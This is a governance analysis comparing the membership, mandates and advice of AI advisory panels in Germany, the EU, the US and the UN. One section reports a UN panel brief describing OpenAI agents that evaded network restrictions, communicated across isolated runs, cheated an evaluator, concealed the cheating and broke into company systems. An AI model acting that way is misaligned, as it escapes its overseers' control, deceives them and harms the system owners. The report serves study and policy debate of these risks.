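### Members, tasks and advice

The table groups members by the main post they held at the time. Industry includes companies, investors, consultancies and business associations, and academia includes research institutes. The EU figures instead follow Commissioner Breton's classification.

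| | Germany: Data Ethics Commission | EU: expert group on AI | US: National Security Commission on AI | US: President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Federal government | European Commission | Congress | President |
| Members counted | 16 | 50 | 15 | 13 |
| Industry | 2 (13%) | 23 (46%) | 8 (53%) | 12 (92%) |
| Academia | 10 (63%) | 17 (34%) | 5 (33%) | 1 (8%) |
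| Civil society | 1 (6%) | 6 (12%) | 0 | 0 |
| Government | 3 (19%) | 4 (8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Hard to classify | 0 | 0 | 2 (13%) | 0 |
| Task | Ethical guidelines and suggestions for laws | Voluntary guidelines, then policy and investment advice | Ways to advance AI for national security | General advice on science and technology |
| Advice on binding rules | A new EU regulation, with bans for the most harmful systems | Consider new regulation; ban mass scoring | Mandatory risk assessments for federal uses of AI, but no fixed limits on use | Members appointed only in March 2026 |

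The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is the hardest panel to classify by sector. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google, but the commission's official member list gives his affiliation as Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation, which would place him in civil society. Another commissioner, Chris Darby, ran In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies. Counting both men as industry would raise industry's share of the commission from 53% to 67%.

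Sources also describe the same people differently. The privacy group EPIC lists Mignon Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator, as a fellow of the Open Society Foundation, whereas the official list names her consultancy. EPIC describes the vice-chairman, Robert Work, only as a former deputy defence secretary, but NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios* adds that he owned a firm specialising in defence strategy. Only four of the eight industry members worked for large technology companies at the time: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

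### What the German commission and the EU group recommended

Germany's governing parties promised a data ethics commission in their coalition agreement, and the government appointed its members in July 2018, a month after the EU group was established. The German commission presented its report in October 2019, after the EU group had published its ethics guidelines that April and its policy recommendations that June.

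The June recommendations are the better comparison for the German report because in both texts the experts were advising lawmakers. Comparing the report with April's voluntary guidelines would exaggerate the difference between the two panels.

The Data Ethics Commission proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels, according to how likely they were to cause harm and how severe the harm would be:

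- **Level 1, negligible potential for harm:** no special measures.
- **Level 2, some potential:** duties such as publishing a risk assessment.
- **Level 3, regular or significant potential:** possibly a licence before use.
- **Level 4, serious potential:** stricter oversight, perhaps including a live connection through which regulators can monitor the system.
- **Level 5, untenable potential:** a complete or partial ban.

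The commission wanted the legislature to develop criteria for assigning the levels, and its summary did not name any Level 5 systems. Fortune (2019) gave killer robots as an example of what the commission would ban. The commission said algorithmic systems should handle at most peripheral tasks in courts and law-making. It also called for action against "ethically indefensible" uses of data, including total surveillance and the deliberate exploitation of people's weaknesses.

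The EU group named one practice to ban, the mass scoring of individuals, and left other red lines for later discussion. Its text prohibited this practice more clearly than the German scheme did, but the German scheme could have led to bans on many other products, so it is hard to say which panel was stricter on bans.

The difference is clearer on binding law. The German commission wanted its measures written into a new EU regulation covering all sectors, with more detailed laws for particular sectors. The EU group asked policymakers only to "consider" new regulation, such as mandatory assessments for high-impact systems, according to a summary on the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2019).

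Under the German proposals, a bank that used another company's software to judge loan applicants would have to tell them so and publish a risk assessment. If lawmakers put the software at Level 3, the authorities might have to approve it first. The bank would be at least as liable for the software's mistakes as for an employee's. Under the EU group's proposals, lawmakers would first have to decide whether to require an assessment.

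Both panels worried about too much regulation. Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* quotes the EU group as writing that "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation should be avoided". The German commission warned that overly rigid laws could stifle progress and leave German companies behind, but it wrote that ethical principles could not replace regulation, especially where fundamental rights were at stake.

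The panels also differed in how they dealt with large technology companies. Veale criticised the EU group for failing to acknowledge issues of power and infrastructure in the digital economy. The German commission raised such issues repeatedly. It complained that authorities had done too little to enforce existing law against "the market giants", and it wanted assessments of a system's potential harm to consider the operator's market power. It also suggested examining options, up to and including licensing, for online platforms that act as gatekeepers to public debate.

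None of the German commission's 16 members worked for a market giant. Its two industry members were Dieter Kempf, president of the Federation of German Industries, and Christin Schäfer, founder of a small data science company. The EU group included a representative of Google. The German commission would have found it easier to agree on a passage about market giants, although nobody has shown that Google's representative kept one out of the EU text.

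The German commission was stricter on only some issues. It wanted to replace the general ban on fully automated decisions in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, with a more flexible, risk-based framework. It encouraged public authorities to automate more of their administrative work, with safeguards for citizens, and was cautious about forcing companies to share data. The EU group asked both whether data protection rules were too rigid for research using public data and whether they protected people too little by leaving out non-personal data.

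### Why the two panels differed

The share of industry seats explains less than it seems to. Even with the EU group's share, the German commission would have had about seven industry members out of 16, and the others could have outvoted them. If the commission needed consensus, Kempf alone could have blocked the proposal for an EU regulation. He may have found it acceptable because it would also bind his members' European competitors, which a German law would not.

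The members' professions may have mattered more. Five of the ten academics on the German panel were law professors, and two of its three government members were data protection regulators. The EU group had no academic specialist in data protection, as the consumer representative Ursula Pachl complained. People who spend their careers applying regulations probably find it easier to propose new ones, and they know what those have to contain. This fits Haas's view that the expertise on a panel shapes how it defines a problem.

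The two panels also had different tasks. The German government asked its panel for "suggestions for possible legislation", according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission*. The EU group had to write voluntary guidelines before it could turn to policy. The task mattered, because largely the same members who left red lines out of the April guidelines called for a ban on mass scoring in June. Even then, they had to cover investment, skills and research as well as regulation.

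The conveners had different interests too. Germany's interior and justice ministries, which draft many of the country's laws, ran the commission's secretariat. The European Commission also wanted the EU group's help in promoting AI, though its officials did not all think alike. Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the European Commission's justice department, sat on the German commission that asked for an EU regulation. He later co-wrote the article accusing US companies of weakening the code of practice.

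The German government had put its questions to the commission under three headings: algorithmic decisions, AI and data. The commission replaced them with two, data and algorithmic systems, because it considered AI only one of many kinds of algorithmic system. Its proposed rules would therefore have applied to a simple scoring formula as well as to machine learning.

The German panel also reported later, in October 2019, four months after the EU group's recommendations. By then the incoming president of the European Commission had said she wanted to regulate AI, so proposing an EU regulation was safer than it had been in June.

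The panels' tasks and timing probably explain much of why one asked for a law and the other asked lawmakers to consider one. Membership better explains some of the contents, such as the attention to data protection and market power. But the government had assigned data as one of the subjects, so the members alone do not account for its inclusion. With only two panels that differ in many ways, nobody can confidently separate these causes.

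Observers also found it hard to predict what the German commission would do. In April 2019, Klöver and Fanta mentioned the commission when discussing how politicians might use ethics as a substitute for regulation, but six months later it proposed a regulation.

### How members received the German report

Members of the two panels reacted differently to their own panels' recommendations. Pachl called the EU group's section on regulation watered down. Within two weeks, the German consumer federation vzbv (2019), whose director Klaus Müller sat on the German commission, turned the commission's recommendations into a list of tasks for EU lawmakers. In BfDI's *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner and another member, praised the commission's report for its emphasis on strong data protection. Both men had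 helped write the text, so their approval is better evidence of their influence on the commission than of the quality of its advice.

Like the German scheme, the AI Act sets stricter duties for riskier systems and bans the riskiest. This similarity does not prove that the Germans influenced it, because the EU group had also recommended rules in proportion to risk, and the European Commission had its own reasons to regulate low-risk systems lightly.

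The German commission also suggested that the law could require operators of algorithmic systems to declare that they would follow an Algorithmic Accountability Code, modelled on rules that require companies to comply or explain why they do not. An independent commission "with equal representation" and free of state influence would write the code, with civil society guaranteed a part in the drafting. The summary does not specify which groups would be equally represented, although that choice could determine how strict the code would be.

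### The US commission on AI and national security

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, a few weeks after Germany appointed its panel. The secretaries of defence and commerce appointed some of the members, and the chairs and senior opposition members of six congressional committees appointed the rest.

This method balanced the political parties. A Republican congressman nominated Schmidt and a Democratic senator nominated Work. But it did not balance companies with their critics, and no member came from a civil rights or consumer organisation. Stigler's theory suggests a convener will pick people who suit its purposes, but here 14 people shared the power to appoint, and industry still got at least half the seats. The appointers may all have thought executives knew the most about AI, or each may have left it to the others to appoint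 a critic.

Congress told the commission to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its "national security and defense needs". Ethics was part of one of the nine subjects the commission had to cover. A panel with this task would be unlikely to propose broad restrictions on AI, whoever its members were. The task also suited the four large companies with employees on the commission, because all of them sell cloud computing, which military AI needs.

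The commission approved its final report in March 2021. According to EPIC, it recommended mandatory risk and impact assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems, and more power for the government's privacy oversight board. These safeguards covered AI used by the federal government. The commission also proposed a task force to recommend legal restrictions on the use of AI. EPIC had urged the commission to propose binding limits itself and accused it of putting off the problem.

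The commission did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons either. That could reflect the views of its members, several of whom had worked in defence, but it could equally reflect the task it was given. A defence commission with several human rights lawyers on it would be a better test of the members' influence.

### The legal duty to be balanced and open

American law regulates who sits on advisory panels more directly than the European Commission's rules do. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a committee that advises the federal government must be "fairly balanced" in the viewpoints its members represent. It must also announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

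The duty to be balanced concerns viewpoints, so counting members' employers cannot show whether a committee meets it. Two executives from rival companies may disagree about export controls but both oppose licensing. A committee that included both would be balanced on export controls but not on licensing.

In its first year, the National Security Commission held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public. Lawfare quoted a commentator who complained that outsiders knew only that the commissioners had met and discussed AI. EPIC requested the commission's records and access to its meetings, got no substantive answer, and sued in September 2019.

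In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in December 2019 that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so it had to release existing records on request. The government then argued that an agency under that act could not also be an advisory committee. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in 2020. He compared the commission to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because the act made it disclose its past work and the law on advisory committees made it conduct its future work openly. He ordered it to announce its meetings, admit the public and publish its records.

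The records included emails from commissioners who worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They also showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form. The two sides settled the remaining dispute in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). The commission closed that October when its mandate ran out.

The commission's text changed after its meetings became public. According to EPIC, an earlier report to Congress criticised the GDPR and called for more government access to data on Americans, while the final report contained the safeguards on federal AI. The membership had hardly changed, so openness might explain the difference. But the final report also took longer to prepare, and the commission had always planned to work on ethics. EPIC had a reason to see an effect because it had won the lawsuit, but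 it did not get the binding limits it wanted.

EPIC's lawsuit was about secrecy, so the court never decided whether the commission was fairly balanced, but courts can rule on that question. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund challenged a presidential commission on policing whose members were all current or former law enforcement officials, and a federal court ruled in the fund's favour. More recently, plaintiffs have complained that DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting body, lacked members with differing points of view, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*.

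### Trump's science council and the dismissed advisers

Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in January 2025 and named its first 13 members in March 2026. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Another member, Safra Catz of Oracle, had served on the National Security Commission. Scientific American reported that only one of the 13 is a university researcher and at least nine are billionaires.

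Two government officials, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, chair the council. Counting them would lower the industry share from 92% to 80%. The council can have up to 24 members (Fortune, 2026), so even if Trump filled every remaining seat with academics and campaigners, the executives would make up half of it.

Trump's order requires the members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The executives come from different industries, including chips, cloud computing and cryptocurrency, and their companies sometimes compete. They may disagree a good deal about how to fund quantum computing. But the council has nobody whose job is to speak for consumers, workers or people harmed by an AI system on questions such as whether AI developers should need a licence.

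The council cannot make decisions, but R&D World points out that it can influence access and financial considerations. A seat may add little for executives such as Zuckerberg and Huang, who can probably reach the White House without one. University scientists have fewer other ways to be heard, so leaving them out may affect the advice more than adding another executive would.

Governments can also change the advice they get by removing advisers. Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that Trump's administration has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers across the federal government since he returned to office. But the administration has not favoured industry members everywhere. Less than a year before the president filled his own council with executives, the Food and Drug Administration planned to remove industry representatives from its committees.

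The threat of dismissal may affect advisers who keep their seats. Members of the National Security Commission served for as long as the commission existed, so they could give unwelcome advice without worrying about reappointment. An adviser who has seen hundreds of others lose their posts has more reason to be careful, and that would not show in a membership list.

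## International scientific panels on AI

In February 2026 the United Nations appointed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to advise all governments. No government could choose the panel's members alone, whereas a national panel is picked by the government it advises. Its 40 members, from 37 countries, report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policies, but officials who write AI norms need an account of the dangers to start from, and its reports may provide one.

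### How the UN chose the members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of the applicants. The selection was meant to reward expertise, mix disciplines, balance regions and genders, include people from developing countries, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No country could have more than two nationals on the panel. The list had 21 men and 19 women.

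The Assembly voted on a single list of 40, though many other lists would have met these criteria. It approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Because the vote covered the whole list, Ukraine could not vote against him alone.

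The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She objected to the UN working on AI at all, so a different set of experts would probably not have won her vote. Other governments wanted to influence the panel's work. China asked the members to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue", and Britain urged them to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and publish it.

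Fifteen of the panel's 40 members come from the UN's regional group for Western Europe and allied countries such as Canada and Australia, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. These figures overstate the panel's geographic diversity because they count members by nationality, and some work abroad. Four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. Only two members are American, but six work at universities in the United States and four at American companies, together a quarter of the panel. A Senegalese professor at Princeton may know Senegal well, but she also shares colleagues with other academics in the United States and applies to many of the same funders.

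### Employers and fields

The table sorts the members by the main post given in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*.

| Main post | Members | Share | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 26 | 65% | Princeton (two members), Makerere, Cambridge and others |
| Company | 7 | 17.5% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Sberbank, Multiverse Computing, CoastGIS |
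| Government-backed research body | 3 | 7.5% | CSIRO (Australia), AI Singapore, Zhejiang Lab (China) |
| Journalism or non-profit | 2 | 5% | Rappler, PATH |
| No employer given | 2 | 5% | |

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke counts four members at large American technology firms, which matches the first four companies in the table. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, doubts the panel can stay free of the industry's influence with them on it. Four other members founded or co-founded technology companies, among them Jian Wang, who started Alibaba's cloud business. Counting them as industry members would raise the industry share to 27.5%, still well below the 46% in the EU's 2018 expert group.

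The members' fields are less varied than their nationalities. Most are computer scientists or work on applying AI. The exceptions include Maria Ressa, a journalist who won a Nobel Peace Prize; Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who also sat on the 2018 EU group; and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online.

Only three of the 40 profiles point to work on AI safety or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). They belong to Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, and Yoshua Bengio, who helps to run LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. The profiles are only a few sentences long, so other members may also work on these topics. Bengio has more influence than most members because they elected him and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting.

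### What the July report put first

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report's "central warning", according to its web page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. At the launch, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, the United Nations reported.

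A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of the panel so far, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the panel had emphasised frontier AI (the most advanced models) and catastrophic risk, and had covered the everyday harms of existing systems and the inequalities behind them in much less depth. They wrote that these priorities mirrored the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt the members' integrity, but objected that the panel had not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether the ranking was a considered judgement or a side effect of the membership.

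One of the five, Virginia Dignum, has taken this side before. She reportedly threatened to leave the EU group in 2019 unless it removed long-term risks from its guidelines. That does not weaken the argument about method, which would apply equally to a panel that ignored catastrophic risk.

The complaint about thin treatment is harder to support. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed eight main findings. Two are mainly about the growing abilities of advanced AI and the difficulty of testing or controlling it, four are about who builds AI and who benefits from it, one is about disinformation and persuasion, and one is about human rights, especially children's. In its summary of risks, the panel mentioned AI-generated images of child abuse and deaths linked to flattering chatbots before catastrophic risks. It also said it could not yet draw confident conclusions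 on several subjects, including how much AI helps people develop biological weapons.

Critics of the UN's approach have praised parts of this work. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, published by Tech Policy Press, agreed with the panel that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over AI, but objected to a global fund that the panel said might help. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case about the order of the panel's findings than about the space given to them, since the speed of AI's progress came first among the findings and dominated the publicity.

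There is also some evidence that the content followed the members' interests. The panel warned of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. It cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, for this idea and at least six other times.

But the same pattern appears in subjects far from catastrophic risk, so if membership shaped the text, it did so in several directions. Ressa is known for defending reliable information, and the panel devoted one of its eight findings to the erosion of "shared reality". Its passages on neglected languages drew on research by two members, Anna Korhonen and Tuka Alhanai. Its explanation of why chatbots produce fluent falsehoods came from an article that another member, Bernhard Schölkopf, co-wrote.

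The UN had already suggested many of these topics, including the linguistic, cultural and ethical effects of AI, so another panel would probably have covered them too, perhaps in less detail. Experts also tend to write about what they know best, and this panel's members had little time to learn about other subjects in the four months between their first meeting and publication.

The panel's definition of AI may reflect its members' discipline. The panel wrote that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and that modern ones learn from "experience represented by data". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that this wording leaves out the people who build the technology and makes software sound human. Computer scientists have long talked about programs learning from experience, so the wording may not have seemed odd to them.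 A panel with more lawyers or sociologists might have begun with the companies that build AI.

### Whose evidence the panel used

Tucker and colleagues also accused the panel of inconsistency. The panel had warned that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, yet its claims about AI's abilities relied heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them.

The charge is partly right. The panel's case study on hacking relied largely on Anthropic's account of its model Mythos and on an article by the browser maker Mozilla, which had used Mythos to find flaws in Firefox. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produced the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. A chart of rising test scores used data from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Neither METR nor Epoch AI develops frontier models.

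Outside evaluators still depend on companies for access to unreleased models and internal records. The panel could have marked which figures came from developers and which from outsiders, as medical reviewers often do with drug trials.

### The brief on AI agents

The panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports. In July it named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments among the likely subjects. The first brief, published on 21 September, instead covered AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision.

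Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel based its account on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research.

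The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, gives two lessons. The immediate one was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, and it described options from fields such as aviation without recommending any.

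Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, thought the panel had put these lessons in the wrong order. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, since the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules. They wanted the panel to concentrate on OpenAI's legal liability, which would justify action without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. They also objected to wording that attributed motives to the agents, such as a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the group's benefit.

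The brief is less one-sided than this suggests, even in the passages they quote. The panel wrote that words like "cheat" were shorthand and that the behaviour resulted from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. It also discussed civil liability, but said that applying it to advanced AI raised difficult questions about causation and about losses too large for one firm to cover.

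Much of the dispute is about what would have happened at a more careful company. If the same agents would have behaved well under better security, the main fault was OpenAI's negligence, and liability law is a good remedy. If training had given them a tendency to break rules whenever they could, better security would have contained the problem without removing it. Bengio said the incident was not the only time misaligned goals had been observed, which supports the second reading. But a company can be liable for how it trains a model as well as for how it secures one, so the critics' remedy could still apply if he is right.

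The panel's membership explains how it treated the incident better than why it chose that incident. None of the 40 official profiles mentions legal work, though some members may have done it. With a few liability specialists, the panel might have tried to answer the difficult questions instead of only listing them. The choice of subject needs less explaining, since METR published its investigation only in August, after the panel had named its likely topics.

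The EU's AI Act Scientific Panel, which has a different convener and rules, took up similar incidents that autumn. Its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment. The EU panel's interest is unsurprising because its job is to warn about systemic risks, but it makes it seem less likely that the UN panel's choice was particular to its members.

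### Rules on dissent and interests

The UN panel is supposed to document disagreement among scientists as well as consensus. In the July report it described its findings as a "broad consensus" and wrote that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues quote this as "no member endorses every point", which makes the members sound more divided than the panel admitted. They complain that readers cannot tell which points were in dispute.

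The panel described disagreements in the research. It reported that forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity range from under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which economic output rises tenfold. In the September brief, it wrote that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others dismiss it. But it did not disclose how its own members divided on such questions. The EU group was more informative in its much-criticised footnote of 2019, where it at least said that its members disagreed about long-term risks.

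The panel also has not explained how it settles disputes. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would get its rules of procedure. Outsiders don't know whether the panel needs consensus or a majority, so they can't tell whether the four members from big American companies could have blocked a passage, or whether Bengio needed anyone's consent to keep one.

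Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. As of July, the panel had not published their declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare this with three other bodies:

- The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them.

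So keeping members' declarations of interest secret would not by itself make the UN panel unusual. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish the declarations and set up a committee that can exclude members from particular decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration's experience supports the case for a committee, since fuller disclosure there had little effect on how many advisers had conflicts of interest.

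### Who can change the text

Members matter most when nobody can edit their work afterwards. The four bodies in the table differ on this.

| Body | Who writes | What governments can do to the text | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | The 40 members | Nothing; the UN does not review or approve findings | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| IPCC | Scientists | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Six to seven years per cycle |
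| International AI Safety Report | Academics led by a chair | Comment on drafts | About yearly |
| EU AI Act Scientific Panel | Experts appointed by the Commission | The Commission can request advice, then use or ignore it | Continuous |

Governments approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line and can contest any sentence they dislike, so replacing a few scientists would not necessarily change what policymakers read. This process is slow and gives reluctant governments a chance to weaken the wording, but it also makes the summary hard for them to disown, because they have all accepted it.

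Governments argued about this when they designed the UN panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from pressure by big technology companies. Governments also wanted to limit the UN's own role to logistics and did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The panel insists that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

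Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a compromise. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would draft the annual report. A council of 40 countries could then amend the report if two-thirds agreed to each change, and could add footnotes recording dissent. Each working group under the committee could include up to three people with industry ties.

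The International AI Safety Report gives its drafters the most freedom. Thirty countries agreed to it at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Academics write it, and companies and civil society groups comment, but the chair and the writers decide what to do with the comments. Bengio's role as chair therefore matters a great deal. He also helped draft the EU's code of practice.

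Although the three bodies have different conveners and mostly different members, their shared concern about loss of control is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. One scientist had a leading part in all three, and the UN panel cites the report he chairs.

The EU scientific panel requires its members to be independent of AI providers, a rule that would have barred the UN panel's members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It might also have excluded Leslie Teo, who leads work on Southeast Asia's largest open-source language model. The UN panel would then have lost someone with first-hand experience of building AI for languages that the big companies neglect.

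### Philanthropic money

Some wealthy donors, like companies, have an interest in what a panel concludes. They fund research on severe risks from advanced AI, and critics suspect that the researchers they fund have too much influence on bodies like the UN panel. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British outlet Byline Times, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but this does not establish that the money changed anyone's work.

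The allegation combines two suspicions about what donors want from the panel. A donor with money in OpenAI or Anthropic might want it to treat the companies leniently, while one who fears catastrophe might want it to emphasize loss of control. The September brief fits the second suspicion better, since the panel used OpenAI's agents as its example of what can go wrong. Tucker and colleagues would answer that the brief was still lenient toward OpenAI, because it treated the company's failure as a property of the model.

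Safety researchers hold three of the panel's 40 seats (7.5%), which gives little support to the idea that they are over-represented. One of the three works for Meta and another for an Australian government agency. At least as many members specialise in AI's effects on society. The case for over-representation rests on Bengio's position as co-chair, but the members elected him and most of them work on other subjects, so his position also suggests that people outside the safety field respect him.

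Counting panel members by field doesn't show who funds them. A specialist in language or medicine may have a grant from a safety donor, and a safety researcher may be publicly funded. Donors can also influence a panel without funding any of its members. Abdalla's point about company-funded posts may apply to philanthropy too. If donors pay for many posts in one field, a convener looking for experts will find more of them in that field.

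The panel has received money from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel has not published the amounts or conditions. Their own disclosures show how hard such ties are to avoid. Their laboratory has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation, Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

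## Resignations, walkouts and dissolved boards

Most panels publish their conclusions and keep their arguments private. Members who resign often explain why, which gives outsiders a rare account of how a convener treated its experts. Unhappy members face the choice that the economist Albert Hirschman described in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which is to leave an organisation or to stay and object. A believable threat to leave gives an objection more force, but the people who care most are often the first to go, which leaves the organisation without its strongest critics.

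### Google's council of 2019

Google ended its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council nine days after announcing it, before the members had met. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, had named eight of its members. Five were academics, in fields from mathematics to philosophy. The other three were Dyan Gibbens, who ran an automation company with business in energy and defence; William Burns, a former diplomat who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

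Only one of the eight worked for a company, so a count by employer would have raised no concern about industry influence. The dispute was about one member's opinions. On 1 April, a group of Google employees published an open letter asking the company to remove James, whose views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Kowitt's *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (2019). Their petition gained almost 2,500 signatures, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019).

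Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had already turned down his seat on Google's AI ethics council, writing only that he did not think it was the right forum. Google closed the council on 4 April, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) attributes the closure to the protests and "high-profile resignations". But The Register reported only Acquisti's withdrawal, and he had declined an invitation rather than resigned after seeing how the panel worked.

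The council gave Google no advice. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath and one of the eight members, wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that they were going to spend a full day testing the company's internal policy on face recognition. When she asked Google how it had chosen them, it said it wanted people who knew things its staff did not, who differed widely, and who would speak bluntly but also listen. By those criteria, James's differences from the other members were an advantage, but the employees thought her appointment undermined Google's position on fairness.

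James rejected the employees' description of her. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) also wrote that her foundation worried about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices, and that the invitation had reassured her. She asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". She seems to have seen the seat partly as an exchange of the kind Stigler described, in which a company earns political goodwill, though nobody has shown that Google saw it that way.

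The council's end had no visible effect on Google's face recognition policy. The company had decided in 2018 not to offer general-purpose face recognition tools to other developers, and still cited that decision in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). In October 2019 it launched a narrower product that recognises celebrities in professionally filmed video. Google had commissioned a human rights review of the product from BSR, which advises companies. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019) reports that Google adopted BSR's recommendations, including an opt-out for celebrities and a check on each customer's industry and purpose.

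Google did get outside advice on face recognition that year, but the reviewers it hired examined one product, while the council would have discussed the general policy. In a later outline of its review process, Google left decisions that might affect several products to senior executives, with outside advisers consulted if necessary. In February 2025, the company dropped its pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The council's dissolution is very unlikely to explain that change, since its term would have ended in 2019 anyway.

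### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

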